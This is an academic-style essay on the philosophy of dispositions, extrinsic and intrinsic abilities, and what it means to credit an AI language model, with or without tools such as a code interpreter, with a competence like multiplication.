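# Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions and the attribution of competence to AI systems

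## What dispositions, abilities and AI systems are

Crediting an AI system with a competence means holding that it has a capacity for some task, such as multiplying numbers, and that its successes come from that capacity. Philosophers discuss similar claims about people and objects under the heading of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck. Much of the discussion concerns how far a disposition can depend on things outside the person or object that has it. AI systems raise the same issue, because many of them succeed at a task only with the help of other software.

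A person who never learned long multiplication can give the right product of any two five-digit numbers if she has a calculator, but can only guess without one. A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, might likewise get long products wrong when it has to produce the digits directly, yet be able to write a one-line program for the calculation. A code interpreter, which is software that runs programs, then executes the line and returns the correct product. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this a "knowing-doing gap": a model can produce a correct algorithm for a problem and still make errors when it has to carry the algorithm out. Some commercial chatbots avoid this problem by handing the program to an interpreter. The textbook adds that people show something similar, since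 many of us can explain long division but would still make a mistake dividing 12345 by 42.

Both cases reliably yield correct products, which raises the question of whose ability this is. In the calculator case, it could belong to the person, or to the person and the calculator together. In the other case, it could belong to the language model, or to a larger system that includes the interpreter. It is also possible that the person has no ability to multiply, only an ability to operate a device that multiplies.

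### Dispositions and the simple conditional analysis

A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. The breaking is the manifestation of its fragility, and the blow is the triggering condition, which philosophers also call the stimulus. The causal basis of the fragility is the property of the glass that, together with the blow, causes the breaking. For a glass vase, it is the irregular atomic structure of the material, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*. The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that different fragile things may have different causal bases, and that the laws of nature determine which properties can be causal bases. A glass left untouched in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time, even though its fragility never manifests.

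The word "fragile" does not specify a trigger. Striking surely counts, but it is less clear whether twisting and shaking do. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) therefore distinguishes everyday terms such as "fragile" and "soluble" from explicit descriptions such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck", which name both the trigger and the manifestation. "Able to multiply" is also an everyday term, since it does not specify whether the conditions include a pencil, a calculator or a code interpreter.

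Once the trigger and the manifestation are explicit, there is an obvious proposal about what a disposition is. It is known as the simple conditional analysis:

> Something x has the disposition to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give response r if it underwent stimulus s.

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the conditional analysis of dispositions. The analysis explains how an untouched glass can be fragile, since fragility depends on how the glass would behave if struck. It also suggests testing for a disposition by applying the stimulus and watching for the response.

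C. B. Martin devised the first counterexamples to the conditional analysis. In his example, a wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, and a device attached to the wire detects an approaching conductor. On one setting, the device makes a dead wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so the analysis classes it as live even while it is dead. On the reverse setting, the device makes a live wire dead just before contact, so the analysis wrongly classes the live wire as dead. A fink is something that, like this device, adds or removes a disposition at the moment its triggering conditions occur.

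A defender of the analysis may object that a fink would have to act instantly. If the wire stayed live for even a fraction of a second after contact, it would conduct for that long, and the conditional would be true after all. Lewis replies that many responses take time. If the response is a current that is strong enough and lasts long enough to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit breaker can interrupt it partway, so the fink need not act instantly.

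A mask instead leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when dropped, so the conditional is false. But the packing does not change the glass's atomic structure, and most people would still call the glass fragile, since its fragility is the reason for packing it.

Adding "under normal conditions" to the simple analysis does not save it, because there is nothing abnormal about a fuse or a padded box. Adding "other things being equal" threatens to reduce it to the empty claim that the glass would break if dropped, unless it did not. Some philosophers accept the simple analysis despite the counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and has only the disposition to break when struck in the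 absence of packing. Lewis instead repaired the analysis by tying the disposition to its causal basis. The two responses differ over whether wrapping a glass, which changes nothing inside it, can change what it is disposed to do.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Settling that disagreement requires a criterion for what belongs to a thing itself. The usual one is a duplication test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) takes from another of Lewis's papers. A property is intrinsic if any perfect duplicate of a thing that has it would also have it, wherever the duplicate was, and extrinsic if duplicates in different surroundings can differ in it. By this test, mass is intrinsic, while weight and being an uncle are extrinsic. A duplicate of a kilogram bar, for example, would weigh less on the Moon.

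The test must cover possible duplicates as well as actual ones. Suppose no man has a mass of 500 kilograms. Then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are popular men of that mass, so a test limited to actual things would class being a popular man of 500 kilograms as intrinsic, even though popularity depends on other people. What a thing would do also depends partly on the laws of nature, so a test for dispositions must compare duplicates under the same laws. A disposition is intrinsic if any exact duplicate of its bearer, under the same laws, would have it in any surroundings. It is extrinsic if such a duplicate could lack it because of different surroundings.

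For people and glasses, the duplicates are imaginary, but a company that runs a language model may have thousands of copies of the same trained network running at once, some with a code interpreter attached and some without.

The test sorts properties, but one can also ask whether a particular thing has a property intrinsically or extrinsically. Figdor argues in *Intrinsically/Extrinsically* that these are separate questions, and that one thing can have a property intrinsically while another has it extrinsically. In one of her examples, some basketball fans claim that Michael Jordan was a world-class player in and of himself, while his teammate Scottie Pippen was one only when Jordan was on the court. If she is right, it would be a mistake to look for a single answer to whether the ability to multiply is intrinsic. A person who works on paper and a person who depends on a calculator might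 both have it, but in different ways.

### Ability, competence and performance

Philosophers often reserve the word "ability" for agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, so a glass has dispositions but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, assume that present language models are not agents but still ask what the models are able to do. They justify this by noting that people already talk this way about artefacts. For instance, physicists hoped that a detector would be able to find the Higgs boson. AI researchers use "ability" and "capability" in this broader sense.

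A tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general ability she gained through years of training. Philosophers disagree about which kind of ability is more basic. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to use it, while others hold that a general ability consists in having the specific ability across a range of circumstances.

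Kadri Vihvelin uses the duplicate test to draw a related distinction. Narrow abilities depend only on a person's internal constitution, so exact duplicates under the same laws share them. Wide abilities also depend on the person's surroundings, and include the means and opportunity to act. The two distinctions usually coincide, but not always. A player with a sprained wrist has no narrow ability to serve this week, yet she has the general ability if she can serve at most other times. A general ability can also be fragile, in that it covers few conditions, as when someone serves well only on a still day with a good racquet. The same is true of a language model that solves a type of problem when the question is worded one way but fails under most other wordings.

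People sometimes fail at things they can do, even when they have the means and the opportunity. The standard account of such failures in language uses the distinction Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits and distraction affect performance, which is why recordings of ordinary speech are full of false starts. The linguist has to infer from such data the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky was explicit that dispositions to respond are at most evidence about this system. On his view, a competence is whatever underlies the dispositions, so no list of them would describe it.

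Later writers have extended the idea beyond grammar. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". It also repeats Harding and Sharadin's complaint that people who evaluate AI often treat a good test score as proof of competence and a bad one as proof of its absence.

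A model may miscount how often a letter occurs in a word. Before text reaches the network, other software cuts it into chunks called tokens, which may be several letters long, so the network never receives the word as letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats failures caused by this conversion as performance failures, which need not reflect any cognitive limitation of the model.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) starts from sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped". People find these harder with each added level, which linguists attribute to limited working memory, since the grammar permits them all. The paper concludes that current language models show no meaningful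 gap of the human kind between competence and performance, on the grounds that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. This conclusion concerns grammar and may not extend to reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues report that prompts containing worked reasoning steps improve models' results on multi-step problems, which is roughly what one would expect if a lack of working room had been limiting performance.

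### The layers of an AI system

A product such as a chatbot consists of a trained network and a good deal of ordinary software. Harding and Sharadin describe the network as a function. It has a fixed vocabulary V of tokens and a large set of numbers, the parameters, written θ, which training has set. The function takes a list of tokens and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary:

> p<sub>θ</sub>(x₁, …, xₙ) = z, where z is a list of |V| scores.

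A higher score means a token is a more likely continuation. The bare model is the network alone, identified by its architecture and parameters. Running it does not change the parameters or store anything for the next run, so any information the network is to use must be in the list of tokens each time. That list has a maximum length.

The function neither accepts nor produces text. A tokenizer turns the user's words into tokens beforehand, and a sampling procedure turns the scores into an actual next token afterwards. The usual procedure first converts the scores into probabilities:

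> probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The operator sets the temperature T. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and at a high one the choice is more random. The system can therefore output a wrong digit even when the right digit has the highest score. The software then adds the chosen token to the list and runs the function again, building an answer one token at a time. Neither the tokenizer nor the sampling procedure changes the parameters.

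Most products add further layers.

| Layer | What it does | Does it change the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the developer's instructions ahead of the user's first message | No. It adds tokens to the input |
| Content filter | Screens requests and answers and blocks some of them | No. It acts before or after the network runs |
| Scratchpad | Holds intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back while working on a problem | No. It adds tokens to the input |
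| Tools | Do outside work on request, as a code interpreter or a search engine does | No. Their results come back as tokens |
| Memory | Carries information from one run to later ones | No, if it is a stored file or a record of the conversation. Yes, if the developer trains the information into the network |
| Harness | Builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of progress | Not in ordinary use. Yes, if it also trains the network on feedback from its actions |

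The exceptions in the last two rows involve finetuning, which is further training of a network that already works. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish it from in-context learning, where examples or instructions in the prompt change the output but not the parameters. They define an agentic language model, one that acts and adjusts to the results, as a language model plus a harness. A harness is also called a scaffold, and a bare model together with its harness and tools is a scaffolded system. Harding and Sharadin count the tokenizer and the sampling procedure as scaffolding too. Background conditions are whatever researchers treat as the setting of a test rather than as part of the thing tested. Which layers count as background conditions depends on where one draws the boundary of the model.

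The multiplication example passes through most of these layers. The harness combines the system prompt, a description of the interpreter and the user's two numbers, and the tokenizer converts this text into tokens. The network and the sampling procedure then produce a line of code, token by token. The harness recognises the line as a tool request and sends it to the interpreter, which computes the product. Finally, the harness adds the product to the input and runs the network again to produce the sentence that the user sees. The network's parameters do not change during this process.

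## Whether a disposition can depend on things outside its bearer

Philosophers disagree about whether any dispositions are extrinsic. Some hold that every disposition is intrinsic, which implies that a person who relies on a calculator has the same dispositions after someone takes it away. Others hold that a thing can gain or lose some dispositions when only its surroundings change, in which case the ability to answer multiplication problems correctly could be one of them. Most of the debate concerns simpler examples than arithmetic, such as glasses, keys and cities.

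### The case that all dispositions are intrinsic

David Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar all hold that dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis's main example in *Finkish Dispositions* is a sorcerer who takes a liking to one fragile glass from a production line. He does nothing to the glass except watch it, but if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that makes it sturdy before it can break. The glass would therefore not break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses, which are fragile. If duplicates under the same laws of nature share their dispositions, the protected glass is fragile too, and the protection comes from a disposition of the sorcerer. Lewis admits that the simple conditional analysis, on which the protected glass is not fragile, also has some appeal, but he finds the principle about duplicates more convincing.

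Lewis adds a case that involves no magic. Willie is a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist, and anyone who picks on Willie gets hurt. If having a protective brother could be the causal basis of a disposition, Willie himself would have the disposition that makes him dangerous to pick on. Lewis thinks this is clearly wrong. The disposition belongs to the brother, because the properties that would cause the harm are intrinsic to the brother.

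In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston describes a gold chalice that is not fragile but would shatter if dropped, only because an angel who finds it garish has decided to shatter it when that happens. He calls this mimicking, which occurs when something outside both the object and the triggering conditions causes the response. He proposes that an object has a disposition if it has intrinsic features that would cause the response, leaving aside mimics, masks and finks. He concedes that this definition is somewhat stipulative. He also leaves room for "bare" dispositions, which would have no causal basis, but does not commit himself to their existence.

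Electrons repel one another because of their negative charge. If physicists discovered that charge consists partly in the state of some surrounding medium, Lewis would have to say that electrons are not disposed to repel one another after all, because he holds that dispositions are intrinsic. He accepts that risk because giving up the principle would commit him to the wrong conclusion about Willie.

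### Lewis's analysis, clause by clause

Lewis built the principle into the analysis that he offered in place of the simple conditional one. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t, and there is some later time t′ such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

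The requirement that x keep B until t′ deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass would lose its brittle structure if struck. Lewis therefore considers what would happen if the glass were struck and kept that structure long enough to break. It would then break, so it counts as fragile.

The requirement that s and B together cause the response excludes irrelevant properties. Imagine a sturdy glass that any blow would instantly make fragile. If something struck it and it kept its colour, it would break, but its colour would not help cause the break. Without the causal requirement, the colour could serve as B, and the sturdy glass would count as fragile before anything struck it.

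A cause is "x-complete" if it includes all the intrinsic properties of x that contribute to the effect, even if it leaves out some events outside x. Suppose that a glass needs two intrinsic properties to break, and that it has one but would gain the other only when struck. The first property would be part of the cause of the breaking, but it would not be everything that the glass contributes, so the glass is not yet fragile.

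The word "intrinsic" excludes Willie, whose only candidate for B is the extrinsic property of having a protective brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an older definition, by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, without this restriction. It defines a causal basis as a property or group of properties that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. The shape of a key is not sufficient to open a particular door, because the door must also have a matching lock. The basis of a power to open that door would therefore have to include a fact about the lock, which this definition allows.

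Lewis's analysis does not make every disposition intrinsic, even when the basis is intrinsic. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, points out that a vase with protective packing inside can keep its brittle structure throughout a blow and still not break. If two vases are intrinsic duplicates but only one is packed, only the unpacked one satisfies Lewis's conditional for breaking when struck. Lewis's solution is to describe the stimulus more carefully. He says a poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it without its antidote. Similarly, both vases are disposed to break if struck without packing. Whether duplicates share a disposition therefore depends on how one describes the stimulus, as well as on whether the basis is intrinsic.

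### McKitrick's case for extrinsic dispositions

Jennifer McKitrick argued against this consensus in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). She starts from the features by which people recognise dispositions, and lists four of them:

- The property has a characteristic manifestation.
- Certain circumstances typically bring the manifestation about.
- A conditional linking the circumstances to the manifestation is typically true of things that have the property.
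- There is an explicit description of the property as a disposition, such as "the disposition to break when struck".

A property with enough of these marks is probably a disposition. None of the marks concerns what is inside the bearer, so the disposition may be intrinsic or extrinsic. McKitrick uses the duplicate test to determine which.

Vulnerability has all four marks, since a vulnerable city is disposed to suffer harm if attacked. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) illustrates McKitrick's point with a defence system, built outside a city, that shoots down every hostile aircraft. On McKitrick's view, the city is then no longer vulnerable to air attack, although nothing inside it has changed. Weight is another of her examples, since a kilogram bar weighs less on the Moon. Visibility is a disposition to be seen when a suitable observer looks, and Saturn loses it when thick clouds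 cover the sky. McKitrick also discusses Bill Clinton's recognisability. A duplicate of Clinton would presumably not be recognisable in a place where nobody had heard of him.

Her example of a key comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Suppose a key opens a front door in the morning, and at noon a locksmith replaces the lock without touching the key. The key in the afternoon is a perfect duplicate of the key in the morning, but turning it in the lock would no longer open the door. The key has lost the power to open this door, so that power is extrinsic.

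### What the key lost when the lock changed

Molnar would say that the key lost nothing. He accepts that some dispositional predicates, such as "can open this door", are extrinsic, but denies that they stand for extrinsic dispositions. The predicate was true of the key in the morning because the key had an intrinsic power to open locks of a certain shape and the door had such a lock. The locksmith then changed the door, but the key can still open any lock of the old shape.

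The same reply works for many other cases, because we can often move the outside factor into the triggering condition. Instead of saying that the city is disposed to suffer harm if attacked, we can say that it is disposed to suffer harm if attacked while undefended. Similarly, the bar is disposed to produce a certain reading if placed on a scale in gravity of a certain strength. These dispositions are intrinsic, so the defence system and the Moon do not affect whether the city and the bar have them. *Abilities to do otherwise* proposes a related view, on which a full description of a disposition specifies background circumstances as well as the stimulus and the manifestation.

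This reply has two weaknesses. First, it replaces the original property with a different one, and people sometimes care about the original. Someone trying to find the key to a particular door isn't helped by learning that each key opens locks of some shape. Second, the reply requires a list of the relevant outside factors. For a key the list is short, but a city's safety may depend on walls, allies, weather and much else. Clarke makes a similar point about masks and mimics, which may be endlessly varied and have nothing in common except their effect on the disposition.

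Park defends the stronger position that the key keeps even its power to open this particular door. On his definition, an object has a disposition if, under some condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way and both would change. The key would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, so it still has the disposition. The city likewise remains vulnerable because it would be vulnerable if the defence system were gone. But Saturn does not change when an astronomer looks at it, so Park concludes that being visible is not a disposition.

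Park's argument about the key would also show that every key can open every door, because any key would open a door if a locksmith fitted a lock to suit it. To avoid this, Park would need to restrict which changes to the surroundings are allowed, and his definition does not. His conditional about the city also seems to count against him. If the city *would be* vulnerable without its defences, the natural conclusion is that it is not vulnerable while it has them. The requirement of interaction is also doubtful, because an unstable atom is disposed to decay and can do so without first acting on anything else.

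Park has a better argument from Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than an explanation needs. The shapes of the key and the lock and the turning of the key fully explain why the door opens, so an extrinsic property of the key would add nothing to the explanation. Park also claims that McKitrick herself regards extrinsic dispositions as causally inert. But in the passage he quotes, she writes only that one common defence of the causal power of dispositions, which identifies them with intrinsic properties, is not available for extrinsic ones.

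In another argument, Park imagines a universe that contains only a piece of glass. Intuitively the glass is fragile, but Park thinks McKitrick cannot say so, because nothing there could strike it. However, McKitrick accepts that a thing can have a disposition that never manifests. Her question about circumstances can be read as a question about what kind of event would make the glass break, and the answer does not depend on what else exists in the universe.

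Defenders and critics of extrinsic dispositions can agree on the shapes of the key and the lock and on what would happen if someone turned the key. They disagree only about whether "can open this door" names a further property of the key.

### Joint and extrinsic potentialities

Barbara Vetter accepts extrinsic dispositions but explains them by intrinsic ones. She uses the broader term "potentiality", which covers both dispositions and abilities. Several objects can have a potentiality together, which she calls a joint potentiality. *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality* (Pickup 2016) gives several examples, including two people who can play a duet, and a boron rod and a pile of uranium that together have some potentiality for a chain reaction.

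On this view, as Koslicki explains in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, the key and the door jointly have a potentiality for the key to open the door. This joint potentiality is intrinsic to the pair, so any exact duplicate of the pair would have it too. The key by itself has an extrinsic potentiality to open the door because of the joint one. When the locksmith changes the lock, the door changes intrinsically, and so does the pair. The pair therefore loses its joint potentiality, and the key loses its extrinsic potentiality without changing intrinsically.

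On Vetter's view, all extrinsic potentialities depend on joint ones in this way. Pickup notes that she treats this as a consequence of her book's assumptions and does not argue for it separately. He also reads her as holding that extrinsic potentialities add nothing to the basic facts about the world. This largely answers Park's appeal to Ockham's razor. Similarly, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, but his being an uncle adds nothing to the basic facts about the brother, the sister and the child.

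The account produces a great many potentialities. Objects can have one jointly even when they are far apart, so a key in Lisbon and a lock in Toronto can have a joint potentiality for the key to open the lock. Vetter holds that potentialities come in degrees, so she can distinguish such cases by their strength. For instance, a glass packed in styrofoam is still highly fragile in itself, but the glass and the styrofoam together have only a weak potentiality for the glass to break. On this approach, whether a city counts as vulnerable depends on how strong a potentiality for harm it has together with its surroundings, and the context determines which surroundings are relevant.

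### Narrow and wide abilities

Clarke explains Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities. Someone has a narrow ability to do something when she has "what it takes" to do it, which includes the skill or know-how to do it without too much luck and the mental and physical capacity to use that skill. A guitarist who is asleep or completely paralysed still knows how to play but lacks the narrow ability to play. A wide ability requires a narrow ability plus the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. A guitarist lacks the wide ability if her only guitar is in a closet that nobody can open, or if she has a guitar at hand but a bully is ready to tackle her when she reaches for it.

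Clarke suggests that Vihvelin may simply define narrow abilities as intrinsic. Her distinction therefore doesn't show that every ability is intrinsic, since anyone who believes in extrinsic abilities can agree that those are not narrow.

Vihvelin treats narrow abilities as intrinsic dispositions, or bundles of them, and adapts Lewis's analysis of dispositions. Lewis considers what would happen if an object underwent the stimulus. Vihvelin instead considers a range of test cases and requires the response in a suitable proportion of them, which allows for abilities that sometimes fail. A test case for a disposition must contain no masks or mimics of that disposition. As Clarke observes, we must know which disposition is in question before we can say what would mimic it, so the analysis cannot explain dispositions without already relying on them.

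Clarke also argues that both analyses credit things with too many dispositions, using an example from Stephen Yablo. A soft-boiled egg's mass and shape are both intrinsic. If someone dropped the egg and it somehow kept both, it would bounce. Lewis's and Vihvelin's analyses therefore imply that soft-boiled eggs are disposed to bounce when dropped. In reality the egg would splatter, but the analyses concern what would happen if it kept its shape. An intrinsic basis is evidently easy to find, which matters for the calculator case.

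### The calculator case

Suppose Ana never learned long multiplication but has a calculator. Someone asks her to multiply 48,213 by 27,064. She types in the numbers and reads out the correct answer, 1,304,836,632.

Ana's ability to give correct products when asked is a disposition by McKitrick's marks. The manifestation is a correct answer, the circumstance is a question, and the conditional "if asked, she would answer correctly" is true of her while the calculator works. A duplicate of Ana without a calculator would lack this disposition, so it is extrinsic. Ana loses it when the battery dies, even though nothing in her has changed.

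Lewis could object that Ana's calculator is like Willie's big brother. On this view, the disposition to produce the right digits belongs to the calculator, because the calculator has the properties that produce them. But the cases are not quite alike, because Willie's brother can step in without Willie doing anything, whereas Ana has to read the numbers, press the right keys in the right order and report the result. At least part of what causes the correct answer is therefore intrinsic to her.

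On Vihvelin's definition, Ana does not have a wide ability to multiply, even with a calculator available, because a wide ability includes the corresponding narrow ability and she lacks the skill that multiplication takes. The calculator makes up for a skill she does not have, unlike a guitar, which gives a guitarist the means to use a skill she already has. Ana does have narrow and wide abilities to *use a calculator*. If "multiply" just meant "obtain a product by any method", knowing how to use a calculator would be enough skill, and she would have a wide ability to multiply. On Vihvelin's definition, surroundings cannot replace missing skill, whereas McKitrick's account gives Ana an ability that depends on her surroundings.

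Ana and the calculator together have an intrinsic disposition to give correct products, because an exact duplicate of Ana holding an exact duplicate of the calculator would also answer correctly. Vetter would use this disposition to explain Ana's extrinsic ability. The explanation does not require the calculator to be part of Ana's mind, though some defenders of the "extended mind" might hold that it is.

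Lewis also recognises dispositions that belong to a pair. In his example, he and a coloured disc are disposed so that he has a sensation of yellow when they come together. He thinks that in a simple case like this, one can equally say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the two together have the disposition. The choice matters when something goes wrong. If Ana and her calculator start giving wrong products, the cause might be her typing or a damaged chip, and one has to examine Ana and the calculator separately to find out which.

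The choice of bearer can also affect whether a disposition is present. Suppose a fault cuts the calculator's power whenever someone presses the multiplication key. This fault is a fink outside Ana but inside the pair. Lewis accepts that a thing can have a disposition even if it contains a fink for it, so he could say that the pair is still disposed to give correct products. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi denies that dispositions can have intrinsic finks. On his view, the faulty pair would not have the disposition, though Ana would still be disposed to answer correctly with a working calculator.

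Ana can be described as having an intrinsic disposition to answer correctly if handed a calculator, which makes the calculator part of the triggering condition. She has this disposition even when the nearest calculator is miles away, and any duplicate of her would have it too. Its causal basis is whatever in her enables her to read numerals and operate the keys. Johnston's definition of mimicking gives a similar result. If the triggering condition is only that someone asks Ana for a product, the calculator is outside both Ana and the trigger, so it is a mimic, like the angel that shatters the chalice. If the trigger includes being handed a calculator, the calculator cannot be a mimic, and her correct answer manifests a disposition of her own.

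All three descriptions can be true together. Someone who thinks every disposition is intrinsic will deny only that the first describes a real disposition, and can still accept the facts that make it seem true. But none of the three settles whether Ana can multiply.

### What separates Ana from a mental calculator

Ben is disposed to work out 48,213 × 27,064 in his head, and Ana is disposed to answer correctly if handed a calculator. Both dispositions are intrinsic, so intrinsicness alone cannot explain why we would say that Ben can multiply and Ana cannot. Other intrinsic dispositions require even less of their bearers. A child who can read long numbers aloud is disposed to give the right product if someone hands him a card with the product on it. Even a white wall, because its surface is reflective, is disposed to display the right product if someone projects it there.

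Ana could also learn to multiply. Vetter would call this an iterated potentiality, a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality. Koslicki's example is a person who has never learned the violin but could. Most people who cannot multiply have an iterated potentiality to do so, which is another reason finding some intrinsic disposition related to multiplication does not show much.

Ben also has extrinsic dispositions. Imagine a community whose members use the word "times" for addition. If someone there asked a duplicate of Ben for "48,213 times 27,064", he would give the product, but the correct answer would be the sum. The duplicate lacks Ben's disposition to correctly answer the questions people around him ask, so that disposition is extrinsic. Clarke raises a deeper version of this problem in a footnote. Some philosophers hold that what a person is thinking depends partly on her history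 or surroundings. If they are right, even the ability to think certain thoughts may not be narrow.

Ben can currently answer in more places than Ana can, and perhaps that is the difference between them. But this advantage depends on how common calculators are. If every room had a working calculator, Ana would succeed nearly everywhere that Ben does. She would be more dependable without knowing any more arithmetic.

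We can distinguish them better by checking which changes would affect their answers. Suppose each has a calculator on the desk, and Ben ignores his.

| Change | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the calculator | A guess | Still correct |
| Rewire it so that the multiplication key adds | 75,277, which is the sum | Still correct |
| Replace it with one that shows at most eight digits | No full answer, since the product has ten digits | Still correct |
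| Make the person forget that 7 × 8 = 56 | Still correct | Probably wrong, since the calculation uses 7 × 8 |

Ana's answers depend on arithmetic done by the device, while Ben does the arithmetic himself. Her contribution would be much the same if the key she pressed gave square roots, since she would still type in numbers and copy what the screen showed. Ben's contribution is specific to multiplication, since it includes knowing the products of single digits and how to combine them. The intrinsic causal basis of his disposition therefore explains much more about why the answer is 1,304,836,632 and not some other number.

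This difference may or may not mean that Ana cannot multiply. Lewis describes two cases that suggest opposite answers. In one, a man called the Hater of Styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. Dishes near him are disposed to end up broken if struck, but not by the direct process through which fragile things usually break. Lewis thinks calling them fragile would be misleading at best and perhaps false. In the other, a virus leaves its victims unable to resist other infections, which then kill them. HIV works roughly this way, and people call it lethal without hesitation, even though it does not kill directly.

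Calling something "fragile" thus implies something about how it breaks, while calling something "lethal" leaves open how the death comes about. If "able to multiply" is like "lethal", Ana can multiply whenever she has her calculator. If it is like "fragile", she cannot, no matter how reliable the calculator is.

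## Dispositional accounts of mind and what makes a disposition shallow

If "able to multiply" is like "lethal", it leaves open how the right answer comes about. Dispositional accounts of mind treat "believes", "wants" and "understands" in roughly this way. On these accounts, believing something is being disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways, whatever mechanism is responsible. Critics reply that a thing could have all the right dispositions and still have no mind, because its mechanism is of the wrong kind.

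### Ryle's many-track dispositions

Gilbert Ryle defended a dispositional account of mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, point out that he counted "covert" behaviour, such as adding numbers in one's head, as well as outward behaviour, although people often describe him as a crude behaviourist who cared only about the latter.

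A glass shows its fragility mainly by breaking, but the dispositions that interested Ryle show themselves in many ways and are therefore called many-track dispositions. Someone who understands multiplication can work out the price of twelve tickets, notice that a bill is ten times too high, explain the method to a child and find the mistake in someone else's working. The conditional "if asked for a product, she would give it" describes only a small part of that disposition.

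Ryle also distinguished habits from skills, which he called intelligent capacities. Each performance of a habit repeats the one before, whereas a skilled person keeps adjusting to what happened last time. Kasirzadeh and McGeer list driving a car and constructing arguments as skills, and tying shoelaces, reciting the alphabet and multiplying numbers as habits. On that classification, even Ben, who multiplies in his head, may only be following a drilled routine.

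In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses brittleness to illustrate Ryle's view of dispositions. On this view, calling a glass brittle is just a way of saying that it breaks easily. It does not mean that the glass is in some particular internal state, and brittleness does not cause the glass to break. So while Lewis could distinguish Ana from Ben by the causal bases of their answers, Ryle would have to find a difference in what the two of them would do.

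The best-known objection to defining mental states by behaviour comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Suppose wanting an ice cream cone is a disposition to grasp one when someone offers it. A person who wants a cone will grasp it only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't mind owing the other person a favour. The definition therefore has to mention her other beliefs and desires, which also need defining. Hilary Putnam added the case of perfect actors who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Block considers such arguments decisive against behaviourist definitions of belief, desire and pain.

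### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, keeps Ryle's idea but does not try to define belief by behaviour alone. He begins with stereotypes, by which he means clusters of properties that people associate with a kind of thing. A stereotypical tiger has four legs, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person consists of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly. Schwitzgebel proposes that every belief has a stereotype of this sort. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes three kinds of disposition:

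- Behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there.
- Cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

Having a belief means matching the dispositional stereotype for that belief to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. What counts as appropriate depends on the context, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief.

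On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a type of beer. He will go to the fridge for a Budweiser, yet he will tell a guest that he has no beer. Schwitzgebel thinks that in such cases it may not be quite right to say either that the person believes there is beer in the fridge or that he doesn't. He says the same of cases of self-deception, forgetting and gradual learning. Once we have described which dispositions Joe has and which he lacks, there is no further fact about what he really believes.

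People can also fail to show a disposition for reasons that do not count against their having the belief. Joe may not mention the beer he knows he has if he is stingy, or if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. He considers counting a failure as excusable when it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances, so that Joe would fit the stereotype again once the bomb was gone. But he doubts that any explicit rule can separate the excusable failures from the others. One has to judge how widely the pattern breaks down and how much the circumstances in which it does so matter.

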